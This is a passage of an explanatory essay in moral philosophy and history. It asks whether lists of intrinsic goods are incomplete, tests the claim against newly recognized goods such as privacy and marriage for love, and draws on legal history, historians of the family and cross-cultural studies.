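# Newly recognized goods in moral history and the case that present lists of goods are incomplete

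## What is a list of goods, and how could one be incomplete?

A newly recognized good is a good that a society, or its moral thinkers, first named, or began to rank much higher, at a datable time. The usual examples are privacy, free choice of a spouse for love, wild nature and self-expression. Many people now hold that all four are good in themselves, while older accounts of the good life leave them out or rank them low. Scholars disagree about how new each one is, and about whether people discovered these goods, made them, or only drew them out of older goods. Honor and chastity, by contrast, once stood high in many accounts of a good life and have since lost much of their standing.

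If careful people in the past listed what is good and missed some real goods, then the lists careful people write today probably miss some too. This argument from past omissions resembles the pessimistic induction in the philosophy of science, the argument that present theories will probably fail because past ones did. Judging the argument from past omissions requires first settling what a person who draws up a list of goods is committed to and what counts as leaving something out.

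### Intrinsic and instrumental goods

An intrinsic good is good for its own sake, while an instrumental good is good because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. We can then ask what is good about pleasure, but at some point the only answer left is that something just is good. That thing is an intrinsic good, and the earlier things in the chain get their value from it. One thing can be good in both ways. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, calls a friend desirable in himself and also productive of many other good things.

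The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is intrinsically good by imagining it existing in complete isolation and asking whether it would be good. He used similar thought experiments to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good. Moore found it absurd that a hedonist has to prefer a world of pure pleasure to one with very slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities.

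The test is much easier to apply to some of the newly recognized goods than to others. It is easy to picture a planet of forests with nobody on it, and people disagree about whether it would be good. But a world containing only privacy is hard even to describe, because privacy is a condition of one person with respect to others. Someone who calls privacy intrinsically good should therefore mean only that a life with privacy is better than the same life without it, even if the difference has no further effects.

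### What a list commits its author to

*Value Theory* (Hurka 2014) describes the theory of value as an account of which states of affairs are intrinsically good and which are intrinsically evil. The simplest form of such a theory is a list of goods, a finite list of the things its author holds to be intrinsically good, for a person or for the world. Anyone who calls a list complete claims both that each entry is an intrinsic good and that nothing else belongs on the list. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore distinguishes "Pleasure is good" from "Pleasure alone is good". Plato and Aristotle both accepted the first statement and rejected the second.

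A list of goods can be incomplete even if everything on it is a good. Showing that the list is complete takes very different evidence from showing that an item belongs on it. We can check an item by thinking about that item, but to check that nothing is missing, we would have to think about everything not on the list, including things nobody has yet put into words.

A list of goods can be complete without naming every good thing. In *The Other Basic Values*, a chapter of his *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis names seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He grants that people pursue countless other objectives, but claims that each will prove on analysis to be a way of pursuing one of the seven or some combination of them. To show that a list understood this way is incomplete,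 one has to find a good that no entry or combination of entries covers, not just one that the list does not mention.

### Three meanings of "newly recognized"

When people call a good new, they may mean that a practice is new. Finnis's example is curiosity, which people satisfy with mathematics and philosophy, but equally with detective stories, daily newspapers and gossip. Detective stories and daily newspapers were invented at particular times, but anyone who already had "knowledge" on a list of goods did not need to add a new item when the first newspaper appeared.

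They may instead mean that a concept or a word is new. Nussbaum (2011) writes in *Creating Capabilities* that for many centuries people failed to see that bodily integrity includes a wife's freedom to refuse sex with her husband. Wives had long refused and husbands had long assaulted them, but people were late to connect this with a protection they already valued elsewhere. A new word can also do much less, and merely relabel something that everyone had valued under another name.

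Or they may mean that people now value a good more highly. People already had the thing and a word for it, but they thought it minor, or useful only as a means, and later came to think it good for its own sake. Someone who argues for such a change has to show more than that the thing is useful, as rest is when it makes people better workers. In her defense of play, Nussbaum argues that play and the free use of the imagination are "not merely instrumental but partly constitutive of a worthwhile human life".

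People may begin to seek a good, name it, and value it apart from its uses at different times. They may seek solitude long before they have a word for privacy, and have the word long before anyone holds that privacy matters apart from its uses. "Privacy is modern" could therefore be true in one of these senses and false in the other two.

### The argument in numbered premises

Written out, the argument from past omissions looks like this:

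1. People in the past drew up lists of intrinsic goods and took those lists to be complete.
2. Some things that they left out, or counted only as means, are intrinsically good.
3. Those things were already good when the lists' authors wrote, and no entry on the lists covered them.
4. People who draw up lists today are not much better placed to notice what they are missing.
5. So a list that someone draws up today probably leaves out intrinsic goods too.

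The argument that present lists are incomplete needs a case in which something came to be recognized as good for its own sake after earlier authors had mistakenly denied that it was, or had implied as much by leaving it out. A new practice is not enough, since it may be only a new way of enjoying an old good. A new word is not enough either, since the old lists may have included the same thing under an older name. New concepts matter when they explain the mistake, because an author who has no way of thinking about a thing will not put it on a list.

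The argument depends on the third premise more than it seems to. Suppose that some goods exist only because of social practices, and that privacy became a good only when the practices that sustain it arose. Then an ancient list without privacy was complete in its own day, and a present list might be complete now and become incomplete only when new goods arise, which is different from having missed something all along. One can also resist the argument by saying that an abstract entry such as "freedom" covered the supposedly new good from the start.

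The decline of honor also raises a difficulty. A rise in a good's standing shows that opinion has changed, but the argument depends on the further claim that the newer opinion is right. Anyone who treats the rise of privacy as the correction of an old error must also explain the fall of honor, which might be another correction or might be a new omission. The strength of the inference depends on the historical cases.

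### Five dated lists

A natural way to begin is to take some actual lists and look. Five will do, spread over more than two thousand years.

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle listed sixteen parts of happiness in the *Rhetoric* (book 1, chapter 5), among them good birth, wealth, many children and good ones, large stature, athletic powers, fame, honor, luck and virtue. In 1930, the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross recognized only four intrinsic goods: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. The American philosopher William Frankena published one of the longest lists in 1973, with eighteen groups of entries ranging from life and consciousness through beauty, friendship and justice to adventure and a good reputation. Finnis's list of seven dates from 1980. The 2011 version of Nussbaum's list has ten "central capabilities", which are real opportunities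 to do or be something: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

The table shows which of these lists name honor and the four newly recognized goods. "No" means that the list does not name the good. If the list has something close, the cell gives that item.

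| List | Privacy | Choice of spouse | Wild nature | Self-expression | Honor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle, 4th century BC | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ross, 1930 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frankena, 1973 | No | No; has love and mutual affection | No; has beauty in things contemplated | Yes | Yes |
| Finnis, 1980 | No | No | No; has beauty found in nature | No; has authenticity, within practical reasonableness | No; an endnote denies that reputation is a basic value |
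| Nussbaum, 2011 | No; has freedom from unwarranted search and seizure | No; has choice in reproduction | Partly: living in relation to animals, plants and the world of nature | Partly: freedom of political and artistic expression | No; has equal dignity and freedom from humiliation |

Privacy and choice of spouse appear on none of the five lists. The table marks both Nussbaum and Aristotle "no", but their omissions differ. Nussbaum's 2011 list includes freedom from unwarranted search, which protects a good part of what people want from privacy. Her entries on love, security against assault and equal worth together rule out most of what is wrong with a forced marriage. Aristotle lists children twice, once for their number and once for their quality, but does not list a husband or wife.

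Lists of goods are hard to compare partly because some are more abstract than others. Ross's list has broad entries such as pleasure, virtue and knowledge, and allows combinations of them, so it can cover a happy marriage or a walk in the mountains without a new entry. Aristotle, by contrast, lists height separately. Finnis quotes a 1968 survey by Thomas Davitt, which found that some authors listed a single basic human drive and others as many as twelve drives and fourteen values. These authors divided the same material more or less finely, and a narrow good like privacy is more likely to be named on a finely divided list.

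The lists also differ in purpose. Aristotle wrote his for public speakers, who need to know what audiences take happiness to be, and he mixed ends with means. His list includes wealth, and in the next chapter he recommends honor because it is pleasant and produces other good things, so his "yes" for honor does not show that he thought it good for its own sake. Frankena, as Finnis describes him, assembled his list from philosophers' accounts of what it is rational to desire for its own sake. That would explain why his 1973 list includes honor, which Ross had earlier left out. Finnis himself asks what is good "for us", so the value of a forest no one visits falls outside his question. Nussbaum lists the minimum that a just society owes each person, and says explicitly that she is not offering a comprehensive account of value. Alkire, in *Dimensions of Human Development* (2002), compares further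 lists from poverty studies, cross-cultural psychology and quality-of-life research, which have their own purposes.

For the first premise, it matters whether the author meant the list to be complete, because otherwise an omission is not a mistake. Aristotle did; he writes that "besides these there are no others to have". Finnis says there is no magic in the number seven, but he holds that his seven goods are "all of the basic purposes of human action". More modestly, Ross reports that he could discover nothing else. Frankena ends his final group with "etc.", and Nussbaum calls her list a proposal that others may contest. The argument therefore clearly applies only to Aristotle and Finnis, and it is doubtful whether it applies to Ross.

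The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the absence of natural environments and species from Frankena's list a "conspicuous omission" in what is otherwise one of the most comprehensive lists anyone has offered. It adds that Frankena might reply that other entries represent them implicitly, just as he left out communion with God because it falls under knowledge and love. The reply works well for a wilderness that people visit and admire, which fits under "beauty in objects contemplated", but it fails for one that nobody ever sees, because nobody is contemplating it. "Life" might cover a forest, though Frankena groups it with consciousness and activity, which suggests he had people or animals in mind. So whether he left out a good depends on whether "wilderness" means nature that people contemplate or nature that nobody sees.

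In a postscript to the 2011 edition, Finnis, one of the five authors, concedes that his original discussion missed a basic good, marriage, which he understands as a committed union of a man and a woman that is both friendship and procreative. He had treated procreation as part of life and companionship as part of friendship, but came to think that neither captures the point of marriage. A revised list still has seven entries because he moved aesthetic appreciation under knowledge. The case shows that a careful author can claim completeness and later decide he was wrong. However, it is poor evidence for undiscovered goods. Finnis says that anthropologists and Thomas Aquinas had identified this good long before he wrote, so the remedy was to read older authors more closely. His new entry also does not mention choosing whom to marry.

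## Is privacy a modern good?

None of the five lists names privacy, and many people would say this is because privacy is a modern idea. The cultural historian Tiffany Jenkins, in *Are We Oversharing Ourselves to Death?*, calls it "a recent cultural invention" and dates the modern concept to 1890. In December of that year, two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that American courts should protect privacy.

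### The 1890 article

In *The Right to Privacy*, Warren and Brandeis (1890) complained that gossip had become a trade, with the daily papers full of details about people's sexual and domestic lives. They also objected that new cameras could photograph people who had never agreed to sit for a portrait. They thought such exposure could cause more suffering than a bodily injury, and that it harmed readers too, who would come to mistake gossip for important news.

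They wanted judges to provide a remedy without waiting for a legislature, so they had to show that the common law, which judges build up case by case, already contained a principle judges could use. Defamation law did not help because it protects a person's reputation, and a report about someone's private life can be painful without lowering anyone's opinion of them. The common law also did not award damages for hurt feelings alone.

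So they turned to unpublished writings. Courts already let the writer of a letter or diary forbid others to publish it, however poor the writing and whether or not the writer meant to sell it. Courts protected pictures in the same way. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), an English court barred the defendant from publishing etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure, or even a catalogue that described them.

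The judges in such cases usually said they were protecting property. Warren and Brandeis answered with the example of a man who writes in his diary that he and his wife did not dine together on a certain day. The law forbids others to publish the entry or the fact it records. But the man does not own that fact in any ordinary sense, and he had no plan to make money from it.

Some courts had relied instead on a broken contract or a breach of confidence, as when an English judge in 1888 stopped a photographer from selling copies of a customer's portrait. That reasoning fails once a stranger can take the picture secretly, because the stranger has promised nothing.

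Having ruled out property and contract, Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts had really been protecting "an inviolate personality". They saw the rule about diaries and letters as one application of a general right "to be let alone", a phrase they took from Judge Thomas Cooley. They reasoned that if the right covers what a man writes about his dinner, it must also cover his appearance, conversation, conduct and family life.

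"The Right to Privacy" set limits on the right it proposed. The right would not stop anyone from publishing matters of public interest, such as a candidate's fitness for office, and it would end once people published the facts themselves or agreed to publication. Spoken gossip would usually go unpunished. But a newspaper could not defend itself by showing that its story was true, because the wrong lay in depicting someone's private life at all.

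In their 1890 article, Warren and Brandeis insisted that the law had "no new principle to formulate", but later scholars have been less sure. Richards and Solove (2010), in *Prosser's Privacy Law*, call the article a creative reading of the precedents. Before 1890 the common law had punished blackmail and enforced confidentiality in special relationships, but it did not protect people against disclosures by outsiders. The new right held against everyone, including reporters and photographers one had never met.

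### Privacy in law after 1890

The first people to sue over privacy mostly complained about advertisers. Abigail Roberson, whose case reached New York's highest court in 1902, sued over a flour company's use of some 25,000 prints and likenesses of her. According to the historian Sarah Igo (2018), in *What Is Privacy?*, Roberson found out when she saw her face on a neighbor's bag of flour. She lost, but after a public outcry the state legislature passed a law against such uses. Georgia's supreme court recognized a right to privacy in a very similar case in 1905. Between the wars, courts began to apply the right to disclosures as well, and Kentucky's highest court ruled that a man had violated it by putting up a sign saying that a Dr. Morgan owed him $49.67.

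By 1960 the District of Columbia and 26 states recognized a common-law right of privacy. That year William Prosser, the leading American scholar of torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can sue), sorted the hundreds of decisions into four kinds:

1. intruding on someone's solitude or private affairs;
2. publicly disclosing embarrassing private facts;
3. publicity that puts someone in a false light;
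4. using someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage.

Prosser thought that these four wrongs had "almost nothing in common" except their name and the fact that each interfered with the right to be let alone. The philosopher Judith Thomson went further in 1975, arguing that the right to privacy reduces to other rights. Richards and Solove complain that Prosser's scheme, which the courts adopted, kept the law from developing. The scheme also makes it harder to say whether privacy is a modern good, since the four wrongs probably arose at different times. People could intrude on each other's solitude in any century, but a flour company could not put a stranger's face on thousands of advertisements before cheap printing and photography.

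Outside the United States, privacy became a human right. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) forbids "arbitrary interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence" and, in the same sentence, attacks on a person's honor and reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* describes this right as completely novel, with no predecessor in any state's constitution. The novelty must lie in the general term "privacy", though, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution had protected Americans' "persons, houses, papers and effects" since 1791.

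Data protection came later, with a 1981 European convention that set rules for the automatic processing of personal data. In 1983, Germany's constitutional court ruled in a case about the national census that people cannot freely plan their lives if they cannot tell who knows what about them. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000) lists the protection of personal data as a right separate from respect for private life, and the General Data Protection Regulation, enforceable since 2018, backs it with large fines.

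American courts meanwhile applied the word "privacy" to who makes a decision, not just who knows about it. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court used a right to privacy to overturn the convictions of two people who had given married couples advice about contraception. European lawyers generally treat such questions as matters of personal freedom. Igo traces how the American idea of privacy moved from property to personality and then to personal data. She argues that people can now describe data harvesting as a threat to privacy only because the concept has expanded so much. Newer claims to mental privacy and to a right to be forgotten would expand it again.

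### The case for novelty

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that the ancient Greeks regarded a wholly private life as a deprived one. Free men spoke and acted together in the city, while people dealt with survival and reproduction in the household. Women and slaves, who had only the household, missed what the Greeks considered the most fully human part of life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's similar reading, Aristotle treated the private domain as one of necessity and confinement. *Care for Language* adds that the word "privacy" comes from a Latin term for a lack, although a word's origin is weak evidence of what its later users valued.

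Arendt's claim is about how the Greeks ranked politics and the household. A man could think politics more important and still not want his neighbors watching him. Quillette's *Setting Man Free from Men* (2025) quotes the funeral oration of 431 BC, in which the Athenian leader Pericles boasts that his fellow citizens do not exercise "a jealous surveillance over each other" and are not angry when a neighbor does as he likes. He was praising tolerance more than seclusion, but the two are closely related, and he evidently expected the crowd to agree.

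Jenkins tells a longer story in *Strangers and Intimates* (2025). In premodern Europe, religion and sexual behavior were public business. Then the Reformation gave people grounds for putting their own convictions above authority. Publishers Weekly's review (2025) notes that she pairs Martin Luther with his Catholic opponent Thomas More because both did this. Diaries, novels and sealed letters followed, as did houses with a separate room for each purpose and back stairs to keep the servants apart. Before such houses spread, families and servants commonly shared rooms and often beds. By Victorian times, as Quillette summarizes her account, people saw private life as having "a value of its own", and the English public was shocked to learn that the Home Office had been reading the letters of the Italian revolutionary Giuseppe Mazzini.

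Jenkins's most striking evidence is that English communities once encouraged people to spy on their neighbors' sexual misconduct through peepholes and report it. The date is uncertain, since her own summary puts the practice in the eighteenth century and Publishers Weekly puts it in the seventeenth. Krishnan (2025), in *Modernity has killed the private life*, notes that by the eighteenth century James Boswell could write frankly about his casual affairs. In either century, people needed peepholes because the couples had gone behind a wall. Krishnan also quotes a seventeenth-century English preacher who warned that "the murderer and the adulterer are alike desirous of privacy". The preacher had a word for privacy and knew that people wanted it, but he thought badly of it.

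Shared beds are also poor evidence of what people wanted, since most families could not afford more rooms. People may value privacy more once they have it. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein 2015) describes a study in which researchers gave shoppers at a mall either a $10 gift card that nobody could trace to them or a $12 card linked to their names, and then offered to swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the other card gave up the extra $2 for anonymity. People who grew up in crowded houses may therefore have complained little about the crowding, and their silence does not settle whether privacy would have been good for them.

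Jenkins thinks that private life as a protected sphere that people value is recent, but she does not claim that earlier societies had no privacy. She told the interviewer in *The Demise of Private Life* (Italia, 2026) that there is "always some kind of division" between public and private, even if it only concerns toilets or sex. Even those divisions vary. Romans, for example, chatted side by side in decorated public latrines.

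### The case that privacy is old

English law protected the home long before 1890. In *Semayne's Case* (1604), a creditor sued a householder who had shut his door against the sheriff. The Court of King's Bench found for the householder, holding that everyone's house is "his castle and fortress", both for defense against violence and for repose. If sheriffs could break in to collect private debts, the judges said, people would not have "safety or quiet in their own houses".

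The protection had large gaps. The sheriff could walk in if the door was open. He could break it down in any case to which the King was a party, provided he first explained why he had come and asked the occupants to open it. The house protected only the householder, his family and his own goods, not a stranger who fled there. The judges dealt with people coming in and said nothing about what outsiders might learn or publish. Warren and Brandeis still ended their article with the image of the house as a castle, asking whether courts that closed the front door to the authorities should leave the back door open to "idle or prurient curiosity".

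Some religious rules are much older and come closer to their concern. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein cite the Talmud, which advises builders not to place windows directly opposite a neighbor's, and the Qur'an, which tells believers not to spy on one another. Looking through a window doesn't take or damage anything, so these rules restrict what people may find out about each other. They also show more than a wish for privacy, because they tell people to respect the privacy of others.

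Anthropologists have found similar concerns in societies with very different houses and customs. The legal scholar Alan Westin, in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), and the psychologist Irwin Altman, in the 1970s, both drew on their work. In Java, for example, people lived in thin-walled houses that neighbors entered freely, but kept their distance through politeness and emotional restraint. Tuareg men in the Sahara used a veil for a similar purpose. Altman concluded that people in all cultures need privacy, though how they regulate it varies. The sociologist Barrington Moore was more cautious about privacy rights. In *Privacy* (1984) he compared classical Athens, the Hebrews of the Old Testament and ancient China, and found that protection from the authorities, as distinct from other people, was much better developed in Athens than in China.

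Acquisti, Brandimarte and Hancock (2022) argue in *How privacy's past may shape its future* that privacy is not a modern phenomenon. They understand it broadly, as "the selective opening and closing of the self to others", and propose that the drive for it evolved. In a summary for general readers that Stuff republished, Brandimarte and Acquisti explain that an ancestor who could sense other people nearby and choose whether to be seen had an advantage. People still notice when a stranger walks too close behind them. They lack such cues online, which may be why people who say they care about privacy give so much of it away. The three researchers conclude that laws should require protection by default instead of relying on users to read notices and consent.

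Their historical evidence consists of examples. When the head of an ancient Roman household wanted an evening alone, he had his slaves move their cots to a remote corner of the house. The Mehinacu of South America lived in communal houses but built private ones miles away. These examples refute the idea that nobody sought privacy before cities and cameras. They give weaker support to the claim that everyone did, because the researchers chose cases where they had found it, and weaker still to the evolutionary explanation, which none of the cases tests. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Privacy and Information-Management Psychology*, Klitgaard and Fessler (2026) did test a model of this kind by asking 425 and then 120 Americans to judge short invented scenarios. As the model predicted, the answers depended on whether someone had acquired the information on purpose and how far it had spread. But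 a sample of living Americans cannot show that the psychology is universal.

The AAAS press release *Privacy's evolutionary roots may help shape its future in the digital age* states that the human need for privacy has "remained constant throughout human history". Brandimarte and Acquisti are more careful, saying that privacy-seeking behavior and privacy norms appear throughout history but allowing that privacy "rights or values may be modern notions".

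### What was new and what was old

Given that concession, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The wish to control who can see, hear or approach us is very old, and so are some of the rules that protect it. Some rules about personal information are old too. *Patient Privacy in the Era of Big Data* counts confidentiality among the pillars of medical ethics since classical antiquity. But that rule bound physicians because of their profession, much as the common law before 1890 bound people who had accepted a confidence. The new idea was a general right over information about oneself, which holds against strangers and the state as well as people who have promised to keep a secret.

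It also took a long time for everyone to have that right. The Roman got his quiet evening by sending his slaves away, and the 1604 ruling that a man's house is his castle protected him from outsiders without giving his wife any privacy from him. Feminists later objected that the privacy of the home had shielded violent husbands, and many Western countries did not make marital rape a crime until as late as the 1990s. When Virginia Woolf asked for a room of one's own, she was claiming for individual women a privacy that the law had mostly given to households.

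Privacy is therefore a mixed example for the argument from past omissions. Some of Aristotle's contemporaries wanted not to be watched, and his list has no entry for it. But people can want something solely as a means to something else, and the judges in *Semayne's Case* defended the closed door for the sake of safety and quiet. Control over personal information fits the argument less well, because ancient Athens had no photographers or databases. Warren and Brandeis believed that the growing "intensity and complexity of life" had made privacy more essential. If they were right, part of what the old lists omit was much less valuable when they were written.

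## When did marrying for love become a good?

A love match is a marriage that two people enter because they love and have chosen each other. Historians often date this ideal to eighteenth-century Europe. The belief that love is the proper reason to marry may be recent, but people fell in love long before the eighteenth century, and church law had for centuries required a bride and groom to consent to their marriage.

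Love between husband and wife was also an old ideal. The New Testament tells husbands to love their wives, but that is advice for men who are already married, and a man could follow it just as well if his parents had chosen his wife.

### What the law required

Medieval church lawyers disagreed at first about what makes two people husband and wife. Gratian, who compiled a collection of church law around 1140, thought consent began a marriage and sexual intercourse completed it. The Paris theologian Peter Lombard thought consent was enough. Pope Alexander III (reigned 1159–1181) largely sided with Lombard. Under Alexander's rulings, a man and a woman who told each other in the present tense "I take you" were married from that moment. If they only promised to marry later, the promise became a marriage once they slept together. The couple needed neither witnesses nor a priest, as the historian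 Stephanie Coontz told Feeley in *Marriage Demystified* (2007). They did not need their parents' permission, and a church court could annul a marriage that someone had entered out of serious fear.

The letters of the Pastons, a landowning family in Norfolk, show the strength and limits of this rule. In 1449, while the family was pressing Elizabeth Paston to marry a disfigured widower of about fifty, a cousin wrote that Elizabeth's mother was beating her once or twice a week. Twenty years later Elizabeth's niece Margery secretly exchanged vows with the family's bailiff, Richard Calle. The family was appalled and had the Bishop of Norwich question her about the exact words she had used. She stood by them, and the marriage remained valid. Her mother shut her out of the house.

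Parents could therefore beat, disinherit or disown a child, but they could not undo a valid marriage. Most people never tested the rule. Lickona, in *Marriage*, a 2014 review of Coontz's earlier book on the subject, notes that engaged couples in the Middle Ages were hardly free to choose in the modern sense, because parents, clergy and feudal lords oversaw engagements closely. Church courts asked only whether the two people had consented, so a woman who said "I take you" because she wanted the man's farm was as married as one who said it for love.

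Propertied families used marriage to form alliances, so they disliked a rule that let a teenager marry by saying one sentence. From the sixteenth century, governments increasingly took their side. In 1556 the French king allowed parents to disinherit sons under 30 and daughters under 25 who married without permission. The Council of Trent decided in 1563 that Catholics had to marry before a priest and witnesses, but it refused French requests to make marriages without parental consent invalid. England kept the medieval rule until Lord Hardwicke's Marriage Act of 1753, which took effect the next year. The Act required a church ceremony, either after banns (a public announcement on three Sundays) or with a license. If someone under 21 married by license without the consent of a parent or guardian, the marriage was void. With banns, a parent could stop the wedding by objecting in public. Couples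 who could afford the journey went to Scotland, where the Act did not apply.

Parliament gave English parents more control over their children's marriages in the same century to which many historians date the love match. Parents may have wanted a veto because more of their children were choosing for themselves. Consent laws did not steadily give couples more freedom, so their history cannot serve as a record of how highly people valued love.

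Consent to marriage became a human right after the Second World War. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights allows marriage only with the "free and full consent of the intending spouses". The Saudi delegate complained during the drafting that the article reflected Western standards. A 1956 convention against slavery classed giving a woman in marriage for payment, when she has no right to refuse, as a practice similar to slavery. Under the UN's 1962 convention on consent to marriage, both parties normally have to state their consent in person before an official and witnesses, and governments have to set a minimum age and register marriages. None of these documents mentions love, and they protect people who accept a spouse chosen by their parents as fully as those who elope.

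### When historians date the love match

In *The Family, Sex and Marriage in England 1500–1800* (1977), the historian Lawrence Stone laid out four ways of deciding whom someone marries:

1. the parents choose without asking;
2. the parents choose, but the child can refuse;
3. the child chooses, but the parents can refuse;
4. the child chooses and merely tells the parents.

He thought that the English upper classes had moved down this list over several centuries, and that by the eighteenth century many of their children were choosing their own spouses, subject to a parental veto. He attributed this to "affective individualism", a growing attachment to particular people combined with a belief that individuals may pursue their own happiness. Before that, he argued, early death and the interests of kin had kept family members emotionally distant.

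Alan Macfarlane, a historian and anthropologist, rejected this chronology. His *Marriage and Love in England* (1986) covers the years 1300 to 1840 and finds no revolution during that period. Ordinary English people commonly left home in their teens to work as servants, saved their wages, and married in their twenties when they could afford a household. Their parents often had little property to withhold and lived some distance away. He argued that they had been choosing their own partners since the Middle Ages, and that the church's law of consent suited a country where people already did this.

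The two historians were partly looking at different people. Stone relied heavily on the letters, diaries and advice books of the literate, and an heiress had far more to lose by defying her father than a dairymaid did. It is also risky to infer coldness from sources that rarely describe feelings. But Macfarlane's evidence does not show that love matches go back to 1300. A servant who picks his own wife may pick her because she is strong and good with cows, and Macfarlane himself described people who weighed the advantages and disadvantages of marrying. He makes a good case that choosing one's own spouse was an old practice in England, but this does not establish that people thought love should decide the choice.

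Coontz gave the best-known account of that change in *Marriage, a History* (2005). For thousands of years, she argues, people married to make alliances, acquire in-laws and add workers to the household. Summaries of her work give different dates for the rise of the love match. Slate's *The Malleable Estate* reports that marriages based on love started to emerge in the fourteenth century and flowered in the 1700s. According to the book's description, marriage moved "into the emotional sphere" in the nineteenth century. Her interviewer in 2007 said that, on her account, people could truly choose to marry for love only from the 1960s, with reliable contraception and paid work for wives. These dates are compatible if some couples first married for love, the love match later became a respectable ideal, most people then came to expect love in marriage, and women finally became able to act on the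 ideal. Slate's reviewer also complains that the book retells other historians' work, so it should not count as independent evidence alongside theirs.

Martins and Baumard (2023), in *Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, cite some of the most useful figures, which come from France. According to Coontz, fewer than 10% of French couples seeking an annulment before the 1760s argued that a marriage had to rest on emotional attachment to be fully valid, while more than 40% did in the 1770s. The historian Maurice Daumas studied manuals of model letters and found that the share of women's love letters in them that referred to love rose from 12% in the early seventeenth century to 45% in the early eighteenth. People who want an annulment are not typical spouses, but they use whatever argument they think might work, so by the 1770s many more of them evidently thought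 that a court might listen to an argument from love.

Coontz's new book, *For Better and Worse* (2026), extends this history both further back and closer to the present. It examines five periods of change, according to New Books Network's *Stephanie Coontz, "For Better and Worse"*. Coontz argues that love is no longer enough. In *The Surprising History of Marriage*, her summary of the book, she writes that the equal marriages most people now want need more negotiation and more mutual respect, "which is quite different than love". If she is right, equality between spouses is an even newer standard than love, and many couples who married for love in the 1950s did not meet it.

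Free Beacon's *Marital Misconceptions*, a hostile review of Coontz's book, reports her argument that women in small foraging bands were free to leave their husbands, and that men began to police women's sexual behavior only after farming and herding had produced property to inherit. If so, some freedom over whom to live with is an old good that many societies lost and later recovered, which doesn't fit a simple story of progress. The review doubts that men in such bands cared little about which children were theirs. Coontz herself grants that there is "no way of knowing for sure" how ancient men and women treated each other. Her evidence comes from archaeology and from bands that outsiders described much later.

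### Falling in love outside modern Europe

Stone also thought that romantic love, if it existed outside Europe, arose only among elites with the leisure to cultivate their feelings. Jankowiak and Fischer (1992), in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love*, tested this on a standard cross-cultural sample of 186 societies. They defined romantic love as an intense attraction in which someone idealizes another person, in an erotic context, and expects the feeling to last for some time. They dropped 20 societies, mostly because the sources were too thin, which left 166.

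They then searched the ethnographies and folklore, and counted romantic love as present in a society if they found any one of five signs: accounts of anguish and longing, love songs or stories about why people became involved, elopement that the source attributed to mutual affection, statements by local people that passionate love exists, or the ethnographer's statement that it does. An affair did not count if the motive might have been only sex or getting meat. They found romantic love in 147 societies, or 88.5%. In 18 of the other 19, the ethnographers mentioned affairs but did not discuss why people had them. Only the ethnographer of the Siriono of Bolivia distinguished love from lust and then denied that love was present.

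This refutes the idea that Europeans invented falling in love. But a single case was enough to count a society as "present," so the 88.5% doesn't measure how many people fell in love or what their neighbors thought of it. Some of the best examples have little to do with choosing a spouse. Nisa, a !Kung woman from the Kalahari, contrasted the warmth and security of a husband with the excitement of a lover. In a popular tale from Song dynasty China, a man falls in love with a woman who is engaged to someone else, and they have to elope. Such a story shows that its audience knew what love was and that people were not supposed to marry for it.

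Some non-industrial societies treated love as a reason to marry. In *Love, Marriage, Family Organization and the Puzzle of Neolocality in Non-Industrial Societies*, de Munck, Korotayev and Ustyuzhanin (2023) ask which kinds of family organization encourage this. Earlier researchers had found, to their surprise, that love was more often a basis for marriage where couples did not set up a home of their own. So marrying for love did not arise only in modern Europe, even if it gained near-universal approval there only recently.

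Literature gives a longer record of people's interest in love. Baumard and colleagues (2022), in *The cultural evolution of love in literary history*, built a database of fiction spanning 3,800 years, 19 regions and 77 periods. Romantic elements increased across Eurasia over the last thousand years, and had increased earlier in ancient Greece, Rome and classical India. Stories from more economically developed places and periods contained more love. To test whether wealth was the cause, the researchers compared European regions that benefited to different degrees from the heavy plough, a medieval invention that raised harvests more on some soils than on others.

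The 2022 study's measurements are rough. Martins and Baumard explain that it used plot summaries instead of full texts and often had to estimate economic development from population density or the size of towns. *An evolutionary case for polygyny to counter demographic collapse* objects that Baumard and colleagues dismiss the church as a cause too quickly, since its marriage rules and people's feelings may have changed each other. Novels may have contributed later. A taste for love stories is also weak evidence of how people thought one should marry, since medieval audiences enjoyed the tale of Tristan and Isolde, who commit adultery.

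A young man with no wages or savings, who needed his father's land to eat, took a serious risk if he married for love against his father's wishes. If the economic explanation is broadly right, people who warned him against it may have understood his interests perfectly well. It would then be a mistake to explain their low ranking of the love match as simple blindness to a good, and the argument from past omissions depends on that explanation.

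### Would people marry without love?

In a study published in 1967, the sociologist William Kephart asked more than a thousand college students in the Philadelphia area whether they would marry someone who had all the other qualities they desired but whom they did not love.

| | Yes | Undecided | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 11.7% | 23.7% | 64.6% |
| Women | 4.0% | 71.7% | 24.3% |

Fewer women than men said they would marry someone they did not love, but most women, unlike most men, would not rule it out. People often retell this result wrongly. Coontz told Feeley that two-thirds of the women, but only 5% of the men, would consider marrying someone they did not love. Others say that three-quarters of the women would have married without love, which counts every undecided woman as a yes.

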